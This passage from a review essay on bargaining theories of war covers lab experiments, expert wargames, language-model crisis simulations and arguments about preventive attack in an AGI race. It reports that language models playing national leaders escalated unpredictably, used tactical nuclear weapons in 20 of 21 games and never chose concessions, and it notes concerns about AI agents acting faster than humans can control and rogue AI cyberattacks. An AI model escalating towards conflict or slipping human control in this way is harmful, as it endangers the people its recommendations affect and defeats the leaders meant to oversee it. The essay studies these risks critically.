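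But the commitment explanation can fit almost any rejected offer in this way. To test it, we would need to know what guarantee Russia would have accepted before the war. Negotiators discussed Ukrainian neutrality and limits on Ukraine's army in Istanbul in March 2022, but by then the invasion had changed what both sides wanted and believed.

There is better evidence that Russia misjudged its opponent. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days. Political Violence at a Glance's *On the One-Year Anniversary of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* says Ukrainian resolve and intelligence were better than expected, and Russian training and logistics were worse. Many Western officials had also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so the mistake needn't have been irrational.

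But misjudgement doesn't easily explain why the war went on. A few weeks of fighting showed that Ukraine wasn't bluffing, yet talks failed and Russia mobilised more soldiers. *Why Ukraine Shouldn’t Negotiate with Putin*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses bargaining models to argue that negotiations were likely to fail. A commitment problem could have kept the war going even if it didn't cause the invasion, because the invasion gave Ukraine a new reason to distrust Russian promises.

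The war may also have required both fear of decline and misjudgement. In the two-period model of preventive war, with total costs of 0.2, suppose Russia thought it would win with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 later. It would have attacked, because 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 is more than 1. If it had known that its true chance of winning now was 0.6, the total would have been only 0.5, and it would have stayed at peace. It would also have stayed at peace if it had expected its chance to remain 0.9. In this example, a historian who found proof of overconfidence would be wrong to conclude that the coming power shift didn't matter.

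### What bargaining theory missed in Iraq

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, examined the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He found that bargaining theory was right about one important obstacle to peace, Iraq's inability to credibly promise to do without weapons of mass destruction. But he thought the theory left out too much to explain the war. Saddam Hussein kept up doubts about his weapons to deter Iran and potential rebels at home, even though he needed to dispel those doubts in Washington. The Bush administration believed he was uniquely evil. Lake argued that both governments had deluded themselves, and that private information was not an important obstacle. Domestic interest groups and neglect of the costs of governing Iraq after the war also contributed.

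Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, replied that the war could have happened without these misperceptions and mixed signals. Saddam had been speaking to several audiences for more than a decade without being invaded. They argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing, because American officials became less confident of detecting a threat in time. They also argue that the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea because North Korea could have done terrible damage in return.

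The two sides disagree about a fact that documents could help to settle. In his response to Debs and Monteiro, Lake says everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing the weapons, so uncertainty can't have driven the decision. Debs and Monteiro say officials weren't sure. Officials who were unsure should have given some weight to the inspectors' failure to find a nuclear programme, unless they thought the inspectors would miss one. Records of officials' private discussions of the inspections would therefore be more useful than their public claims.

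Documents can't settle the rest of the dispute so easily. Debs and Monteiro don't consider something a real cause if the war could have happened without it. To apply that test to Saddam's mixed signals, we have to imagine how the United States would have treated Iraq if it had opened everything to inspection, which it never did.

Lake's point about the costs of governing Iraq is harder to answer. A model can assume that a government expects a war to cost little, but then it can't explain that expectation. An article in Washington Monthly adds that the occupation was part of the American plan from the start, and that Debs and Monteiro's theory doesn't clearly explain it. Lake called for a new behavioural theory of war, though he still sees value in the older theory of war as failed bargaining. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe that theory as a major advance on the view that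 states simply seek victory.

### Searching the records for audience costs

Two other studies looked for evidence of audience costs, the penalties that are supposed to make democratic leaders' threats believable, in many crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) surveyed the international crises since 1945 that involved the United States and concentrated on those in which a democratic leader made a public threat and the public cared about the issue. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) studied crises between great powers that involved a democracy and ended without war. Both studies found little support for audience cost theory.

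According to Lorentzen and colleagues, leaders who failed to carry out a threat did suffer some political damage at home in all but one of Snyder and Borghard's cases. But voters punished leaders only when the voters had already wanted war, which suggests that they objected to the policy rather than to the broken threat.

Fearon replied that the theory compares a leader who threatens and retreats with the same leader making no threat. Suppose a president's approval falls from 60 to 50 per cent after a retreat. The audience cost is 10 points if approval would have stayed at 60 without the threat, but zero if it would have fallen to 50 anyway because hawkish voters deserted the president. The historical record shows approval after the retreat, but not what it would have been without the threat.

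Defenders of the theory also argue that leaders have good reason not to admit that they tried to tie their own hands, so the lack of such admissions proves little. Slantchev pointed out that in several of Trachtenberg's crises neither side was willing to use force, so nobody should expect the mechanism to appear in them. These objections are reasonable, but they don't explain why voters who opposed war failed to punish broken threats. The findings don't contradict Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's statistical estimates, which use a much broader definition of audience costs.

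### From one war to many

Snyder, Borghard and Trachtenberg chose cases where audience costs should have been easiest to see. *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* notes that even scholars who value case studies doubt that the findings apply widely, but suggests that very easy and very hard cases may be an exception. A theory that fails an easy test probably won't do better on a hard one. But it is difficult to agree in advance on which cases are easy.

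Without such an argument, researchers can learn almost nothing from one war about how often a mechanism operates. Suppose a researcher picks a war at random and proves that fear of decline caused it. If such fear caused fewer than 5 per cent of wars, the chance of picking one would have been below 5 per cent, so at the usual 5 per cent significance level the researcher can reject only frequencies below 5 per cent. Researchers who choose a war because it looks preventive can't conclude even that.

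To estimate how often a step in a model occurs, researchers would have to trace that step in every case of a certain kind. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman did this for the collapse of democracies between 1980 and 2000. One influential model implies that the rich overthrow democracy in unequal countries to stop the poor from taxing them. Haggard and Kaufman found seven collapses in highly unequal countries, but evidence of that motive in only two.

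In *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road*, Bennett and Braumoeller (2022) argue that researchers can combine formal models, statistics and case studies if they relax some of each approach's usual assumptions. A combined study of preventive war could take its list of wars from a dataset, then use documents to establish whether each attacker expected to grow weaker. It would depend mostly on old wars, because governments usually keep such documents secret for decades.

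## Can experiments and simulated crises stand in for wars?

Researchers who run an experiment decide what each player can do, knows and stands to lose, so they don't have to wait for archives to open to find out. They can also choose at random which players face a commitment problem, which rules out selection effects. But nobody in a laboratory is deciding whether to start a war, so the results apply to war only if people there respond to power shifts and broken promises much as governments do.

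### Seventy students and a ten-point prize

In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) tested both of Fearon's explanations in a single experiment, which he later published as *Rationalist Experiments on War*. He asked 70 Harvard students to imagine leading a country in a dispute over a prize worth ten points. They bargained in pairs, anonymously and by computer.

One player in each pair will be stronger in the second stage of the game than in the first. In each stage, this rising player demands a share of the prize, and the declining player accepts or fights. If the declining player accepts in the first stage, the two bargain again in the second, and only the second agreement pays out. A war in the first stage gives each player 5 points because they are equally strong. A war in the second stage gives the rising player 7 and the declining player 3. Fighting costs each player 2 points in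 either stage.

The game had two versions, which differed only in whether the rising player could break the agreement by changing its demand in the second stage. Power shifted by the same amount in both. When the demand could change, a declining player who waited could then get only 3 − 2 = 1 by fighting, so the rising player could demand 9. Fighting at once was worth 5 − 2 = 3, so a declining player who foresaw this should have attacked. When the first demand was binding, the rising player should have demanded 7, and the declining player should have accepted the remaining 3, since war offered no more.

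Quek also varied what players knew. Half the groups knew that war cost everyone 2 points. In the others, players knew only their own cost and were told that the computer would give each player a cost between 0 and 4.

Each student stayed in one information group and played five rounds with binding demands and five without, facing a new opponent each time. Half of the students played the five without binding demands first. Quek paid 50 cents a point for nine rounds chosen at random, so a war in one of those rounds cost each side a dollar. The average student earned $19.87 in an hour.

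| | War if costs are public | War if costs are private |
|---|---|---|
| Binding demands: theory | Never | Sometimes |
| Binding demands: result | 17% | 23% |
| Changeable demands: theory | Always | Always |
| Changeable demands: result | 63% | 55% |

Overall, 59 per cent of games ended in war when the rising player could change its demand, and 20 per cent when it couldn't. When the rule changed after the fifth round, wars immediately rose from 22 to 67 per cent of games among students who lost the protection of binding demands, and fell from 63 to 25 per cent among those who gained it. The fear that led to these wars was justified, because rising players who could go back on their first agreement did so 93 per cent of the time.

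The students' play was still far from the equilibrium. Theory predicts no wars when demands are binding and costs are public, but about one in six of those games ended in war. Perhaps some declining players refused 3 points out of 10 because it seemed unfair, as people often do in other bargaining experiments. Roughly four in ten games with changeable demands stayed peaceful, although theory predicts war in all of them.

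### Why private information seemed not to matter

Quek calls the effect of private information surprisingly subdued and lists it as lacking experimental support. But his design gave the effect very little chance to appear. He gave every player a cost of 2, despite what the instructions said, so that differences in cost couldn't affect the comparison.

When demands are binding, a rising player who believes the instructions does best by demanding 6 or 7, each of which is worth 5.4 points on average. A demand of 7 risks war with an opponent whose cost is 0 or 1, but the experiment had no such opponents. A player whose cost is 2 gets 3 points from war and does at least as well by accepting either demand. When demands can change, the theory predicts war whatever the players know. So with the costs Quek assigned, the theory doesn't predict extra wars from private information in either version of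 the game, and the small differences he found are roughly what we should expect if it is right. A better test would give players costs that really differ.

The result on commitment is much stronger, but it depends on two rules. The rising player can't pay anything in advance, because only the second agreement counts, and the rising player always makes the demand. If the declining player set the terms in the second stage, it could leave its opponent 5 points, as much as the opponent could get by fighting, and keep 5 for itself. That is more than the 3 it could get by attacking at once, so there would be no reason for war. The experiment shows that people react strongly to a commitment problem when they face one, but not how often rising states lack the means to pay in advance or to give up some control over later terms.

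### Japan and the oil embargo

Quek compared his result with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. That summer the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which depended on them. Japanese leaders could see that their navy would grow weaker as its oil reserves ran down. Quek examined records of their deliberations from before and after the embargo and found that they quickly came to actively favor war.

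This is a better comparison than most case studies allow, because Japan's ideology and political system didn't change over those few months. But the embargo also made peace worse for Japan immediately. A government might attack because it can't bear the shortage, even if it doesn't fear how a stronger rival will treat it later. This is closer to the "costly peace" that Wolford distinguishes from a commitment problem. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what Japanese leaders expected to happen if they gave way. It would weaken the commitment explanation if they expected the United States to restore the oil and then leave them alone, and support it if they expected new demands as soon as their oil ran out.

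### When a longer future makes war more likely

People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because they can punish anyone who cheats. In the preventive-war model, a longer future makes cooperation less likely, because the declining side has more to lose by waiting. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this prediction with 72 students.

His game follows Fearon's model more closely than Quek's does. In each period the rising player offers a division of a prize worth 1. If the other player refuses, the computer draws a winner, who gets the whole prize in that period and every later one, and both players pay 0.2. The declining player wins the draw with probability 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 afterwards. After each period the game continues with a fixed probability, which was 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the rest.

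If the chance of the game continuing is 0.7, it lasts about 3.33 periods on average. Fighting at once is then worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to the declining player. Fighting in the second period is worth only 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the rising player will offer no more than that. Even if the declining player gets the whole prize today, waiting is worth 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56, which is less than 2.13, so it should refuse any offer.

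If the chance of continuing is 0.3, the game lasts about 1.4 periods on average. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 to the declining player, and the future is worth about 0.07 today, so the declining player should accept any first offer of at least 0.73. The rising player should offer 0.73.

Each student played everyone else in the session once, and then they all did so again. These are the shares of first-period offers that the declining player rejected:

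| | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0% | 100% |
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The first time through, the length of the future made no difference to the overall rejection rate. The second time, rejections were 12 percentage points more common with a long future, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The gap was small partly because students facing a short future often received poor offers. Their offers averaged 0.56 the first time and 0.63 the second, well short of 0.73, and it made sense to refuse many of them.

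The difference is clearest among generous offers, which students rejected more often when the future was long. This gap appeared the first time through, and the second time it was wider and very unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is slightly less secure than the others, because players chose how much to offer and their choices differed between the two groups. But the strategies students reported afterwards also had higher minimum demands when the future was long.

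Tingley thinks the students were learning. In a follow-up, undergraduates who had just attended a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an average offer than classmates who hadn't, though the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. If learning does matter, it is hard to know which set of results applies to governments. A cabinet facing a rising rival for the first time might behave like the students in their early games, who responded less strongly to the length of the future. But a cabinet also has advisers and historical examples to learn from, and Tingley expects experienced officials would reach the equilibrium sooner.

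### Would leaders behave like students?

Both experimenters acknowledge that their players weren't heads of government. Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders should be less sensitive to the length of the future than students are. That is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effect but not of its size, so a researcher couldn't use either experiment to work out how large a power shift must be to cause a war.

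The stakes are also tiny. Quek replies that the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. He adds that people probably fear a broken promise more when lives depend on it, in which case the laboratory understates the effect. But it could just as well overstate the effect, because a leader who expects a hundred thousand deaths may look much harder for a way to make a promise believable than a student whose choice of war kills nobody.

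Governments may also decide differently from individuals. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), a survey of other experiments, found that groups tend to play closer to equilibrium than individuals do. Cabinets might therefore fit the models better than students do. But cabinets also contain people with different interests, and neither experiment includes a leader who gains from a war while others suffer its harms.

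We learn more from an experiment when the model fails, because the experiment is an easy test. The players know the payoffs, the researcher enforces the rules, and nothing else is going on. If students had ignored a coming power shift here, it would be hard to believe that governments respond to shifts they can barely measure. Historical researchers choose easy cases for a similar reason. The commitment explanation passed its easy test. Other researchers can also repeat such a test, and *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (Reed, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports another set of experiments that assigned the commitment problem at random.

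The theory of costly signals did less well. In Quek's later experiments, which recruited large, varied samples of Americans online, players with high resolve were more likely to pay for a threat, as the theory predicts. But their opponents didn't reliably respond as the senders expected, so the money was often wasted. If mobilising an army works as a signal, it must be because governments read such signals better than these volunteers did. Even so, Tingley's results are a reason not to give up on a model after one failure, because overall rejection rates differed as the model predicts only after his students had practised.

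### Experts in an AI crisis

No war has yet been fought over advanced AI, so researchers have turned to games in which experts act out a crisis. The experts are more like real decision-makers than laboratory subjects are, but these games usually lack the controls that make a laboratory experiment informative.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants play advisers to the US president. They first learn that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

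Participants disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about the effects of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Participants who worried more about its dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Many wanted a quick way to judge whether the technical claims were true.

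This fits the preventive-war model in one respect, since people who expected a larger shift in power favoured stronger action. But the participants held their beliefs before the exercise, and someone who already favours confronting China may be more inclined to believe that AGI would give it a decisive advantage. And because everyone was advising the same government, the exercise can't show whether two governments would have reached a deal.

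RAND could test the effect of beliefs fairly easily. It could tell half the groups that intelligence agencies expect a Chinese lead to last for years, and the other half that American companies would catch up within months, then compare the recommendations. Six runs would be too few, but Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios in about a year, and according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds. RAND presents these games as a way to prepare decision-makers and try out policies. They may do that well, and preparation doesn't require a comparison group.

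*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a related exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack. Participants concluded that the government needed better ways to analyse such an attack, tougher infrastructure and a response plan, all in advance. This is useful advice about readiness, but the exercise does not test whether AI agents would launch such an attack, because the scenario assumes they have.

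The same difficulty affects games with opposing teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with twelve players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision is some evidence about what experts might do, but the higher risk of invasion is the moderator's opinion.

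*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) looked for recurring patterns in 43 sessions, using the recollections of the people who ran them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes take military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

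This looks like preventive war, and the attack comes from the side that the model predicts. But we know only that this happens "sometimes", not how often governments in the same position held back. The game's rules also determine how much power the leader would gain, which is one of the main points of disagreement. If a game makes advanced AI overwhelmingly powerful, and clever players attack whoever is about to get it, the game shows only how such players respond to that assumption. We'd learn more if the designers reran the game with weaker AI and the attacks stopped.

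### When language models play

Games with human experts are slow and expensive. A researcher can instead have a language model play a government and run the crisis many times.

In one of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They ran ten simulations for each combination of model and starting scenario. In each simulation, eight invented countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for fourteen turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

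A language model's escalation in a simulated crisis is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and had OpenAI language models simulate similar teams. The experts and the models made many of the same broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour changed with the instructions and with how they simulated a discussion. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model in place of real people, since real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably make different choices.

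In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them. No model ever chose any of the several concessions available. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one, so anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have badly underestimated its aggression.

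No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises. Payne's scenarios may have been more extreme than those crises, but a rate of 20 in 21 is a good reason to doubt that these models can stand in for human leaders. Even when a model behaves as a theory of war predicts, its behavior is not strong evidence for the theory. Language models' training text includes a great deal of writing about deterrence and bargaining, so a model that makes a credible threat may just be reproducing Schelling's ideas.

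The results are more useful as evidence about the models. If a government used a language model to recommend moves in a crisis, the model's tendencies would be part of the situation, and it would make sense to test them, just as it makes sense to test a missile. The range of conditions tested would then matter more than the number of games. Running the same model a thousand times on one scenario would give a precise estimate of its behaviour in that scenario, but would show little about the effect of a deadline or a reworded instruction, and even less about the developer's next model.

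*AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which models that were aware of the risks of escalation could still spiral towards conflict through moves and countermoves. It also warns that AI agents might trade dozens of moves a day, too fast for human leaders to keep control. Whether that happens depends partly on how much authority governments give the agents, which an experiment on the models alone can't measure. A researcher could study this by putting officials in charge of the models and randomly varying how much time the officials have to overrule a recommendation.

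Quek's game would also be easy to run with language models. It would show whether they attack less often when the other side's promises are binding, as his students did. A model that attacked just as often either way would be dangerous in a crisis, because outside guarantees and inspections would not restrain it.

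## What do the arguments about AI and war claim?

The preventive-war model requires a large shift in power, which ordinary economic growth rarely produces. Some scholars think AGI could produce one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that if the United States races to build AGI first, it might lose the race to China, start a war, or lose control of the AI. Scholars have used bargaining theory to analyse a war between states over AGI and a war between people and AI systems.

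### A rival close to AGI

The argument about states is that if each generation of AI systems helps build the next one faster, a country's small lead could soon become huge. That country might develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task, and use it to design weapons that no rival could resist. A rival that expects this may prefer to attack while it still can.

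Part of the evidence that progress would be so fast is a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

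Rendall and colleagues also describe an information problem. A government can count its rival's missiles but can't precisely measure the rival's AI, and a cyberattack may have compromised its own forces without its knowledge. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

The preventive-war model shows what the argument about power shifts needs. Suppose A and B are equally strong and B is close to AGI. They divide one prize today and another in each of ten later periods. If A waits, there is a chance q that B becomes able to take everything, and otherwise the two stay equal. A's average chance of winning a later war is then 0.5(1 − q), and A attacks if:

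0.5 + 10 × 0.5q − (cA + cB) > 1

How likely domination has to be before A attacks depends on what a war would cost:

| Total cost of war, where one period's prize is worth 1 | A attacks if the chance of domination is above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4.5 or more | No chance is high enough |

Much of the disagreement about war over AGI is really about these two numbers.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

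Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI projects would be relatively easy to attack, and that this could prevent war. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) If one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading the training of its AI or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this won't make the bid. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and say the leading AI powers are already in it.

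"Superintelligence Strategy" distinguishes two advantages that a state might gain from a bid for AI dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its rivals in most respects but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel those deterrents too, and could leave other countries as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. To keep the threat of sabotage stable, the paper recommends clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what goes on inside them.

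In bargaining terms, the threat of sabotage removes the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. This depends on rivals being able to see what a country is building, as in Debs and Monteiro's work on nuclear programmes.

An attempt to build superintelligence may be hard to detect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, and that an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. Miles Brundage doubts that outside observers could tell from visible signs alone what a country is using its computers for. He is more hopeful about combining several methods, including tracking how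 companies and countries use their computing power.

Another difficulty is how the leading state would respond to sabotage. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the same collection that a state losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Suppose the leader's AI programme is worth 9 and the follower's is worth 5. If each destroys the other's, the follower loses 5 but also erases a disadvantage of 4. This makes the follower's threat of sabotage more believable, as MAIM requires. But it also means the leader can't prevent unprovoked sabotage by threatening to respond in kind. It would have to threaten something worse, and few governments would believe a threat of war over a small cyberattack that nobody can trace with confidence. Mueller and two colleagues had already discussed MAIM in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI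 advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Nuclear powers can't avoid being vulnerable to each other, because missile defence is so difficult and a few warheads do so much damage. American AI is spread across many privately owned sites, and Mueller thinks it would be hard, both physically and politically, to make all of it vulnerable enough to reassure China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend making the AI sector more resilient, so that the country can avoid disaster however the race goes. Under MAIM, a rival could mistake such hardening for preparation for a bid for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that the transition could make relations between great powers more volatile, but proposes mutual restraint,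 assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Like Iraq's raids on the Bushehr reactor, these attacks took place in a war that had started for other reasons, so they don't show that fear of AGI would cause a war.

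### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash start from the claim that AGI will radically change the balance of power, and ask whether states would then go to war over it. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, sets out a framework of variables that create pressure for preventive attack and applies it to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that attacks are more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one.

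Mueller, who has written with Burdette on AI and war, gives several reasons for expecting few attacks. Fear of a rival leads to war only if deterrence also fails, and it usually doesn't. Leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large, and the harm a war between great powers would do is obvious. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the technology and put it to better use. Attacking American laboratories would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

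The preventive-war model suggests that a monopolist would be readier to attack partly because it starts out stronger. Suppose A has AGI and would win a war with probability 0.9 today, but only 0.5 once B catches up. Compare this with an A that would win with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.1 once B gets AGI. The loss is 0.4 in both cases, but with one later period, the monopolist attacks if the total cost of war is below 0.3, while the equal state wouldn't attack even if war had no cost. With ten later periods the limits are 3.9 and 3.5, so the difference matters less if the stakes last. The nuclear cases fit the model here, since the attackers were usually much stronger than their targets. A monopolist may also be readier to attack because it would know what AGI can do, while a state without it would have to guess.

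Even so, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. Some people wanted it to threaten an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite one of them, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, as an example of how a coming power shift can make people consider measures they would otherwise find unthinkable.

### Can AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

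James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the two main explanations of war, thinks AGI is unlikely to produce the shift in power that these arguments assume. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a country with AGI, or even superintelligence, still couldn't safely invade a country with nuclear weapons.

AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and destroy them all at about the same time. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each target, it rises to 90 per cent. But Fearon points out that nobody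 could test such an operation in advance, so even a superintelligent planner couldn't estimate its chances reliably. The defender could also use decoys to make the problem much harder.

A cyberattack could stop the enemy from giving orders to its nuclear forces, but probably only for a while. Fearon expects governments to respond by disconnecting their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using codes that sender and receiver keep on paper.

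Perfect defence seems even harder to him. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that can't get its missiles through could smuggle a bomb in or release one from a ship near a port. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

Fearon also doubts that rapid economic growth would let a country dominate its rivals. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can still win if it cares more about what is at stake.

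If Fearon is right, the chance of domination in the preventive-war example is low. The follower would also lose a lot by attacking openly, because the same kind of weapons that protect it from the leader also protect the leader. Those weapons offer much less protection against covert sabotage, which MAIM mostly relies on.

Fearon's argument still allows for several dangers. AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, for instance by disabling American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. It could weaken confidence in existing nuclear deterrents and start an expensive arms race to restore it. In a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. Fearon also sets aside AI that could control the minds of leaders, since no policy would be much use against it. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons and spread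 propaganda.

Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### What if leaders believe it anyway?

Mueller argues more generally that whether states attack depends on what their leaders expect AGI to do, so knowing its true effects isn't enough to tell whether there will be a war. In the earlier example, suppose an attack would cost 0.2 and the true chance of domination is 5 per cent. A government that knew this wouldn't attack, but one that believed the chance was 20 per cent would. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race could be in a position like Japan's in 1941.

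There is a little evidence of how governments see AI. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. This suggests that a private company's success could alarm a foreign government even if the company's own government didn't control it. The research doesn't show how close anyone came to considering an attack.

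Because beliefs about AGI matter, Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do. He concedes that the US government has little influence over these beliefs compared with AI companies, which have good reason to impress investors. The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from the RAND study of preventive attack: officials need to understand how powerful AI might become, but those who believe it could become very powerful may also be more willing to attack.

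The RAND collection also contains a disagreement about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous, which roughly matches the division between private information and commitment problems. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety, and because a state might feel it had to strike before a rival neutralised its nuclear deterrent. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period of uncertainty that worries Kreps, but would leave less time to negotiate over the shift in power.

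### Can the leader promise restraint?

A rival that fears domination might not attack if the leading country could make a believable promise not to dominate it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. They see this as in the United States' own interest, because it could help the country avoid a damaging war.

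The first of the two problems they identify comes from the power shift itself. Suppose a president publicly promises restraint. If domination would be worth 100 to the country, and the reputation lost by breaking the promise is worth only 10, even a president who planned to dominate everyone would make the promise and then break it, so rivals would learn nothing from the promise. Reputation might also matter less to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

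The second problem is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Most models of signalling assume that a state's preferences stay fixed. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be believable if preferences were fixed can stop being believable if they can change.

The remedies they discuss include instructing AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, building limits into hardware, and changing who decides how to use the systems. Some of their more speculative ideas would make domination very difficult or impossible, so rivals wouldn't need to trust American intentions. These ideas partly depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

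Patell and Guest think the United States would find it hard to demonstrate restraint if everyone were certain it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Under more realistic uncertainty, its promise of restraint doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The overall chance of domination is 24 per cent, which is above the 14 per cent threshold for attacking in the example where war costs 0.2. If American promises cut the last figure to 40 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 12 per cent and the rival waits.

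### A race model taken apart

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first wins and receives W, and the other receives a smaller payoff, L. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

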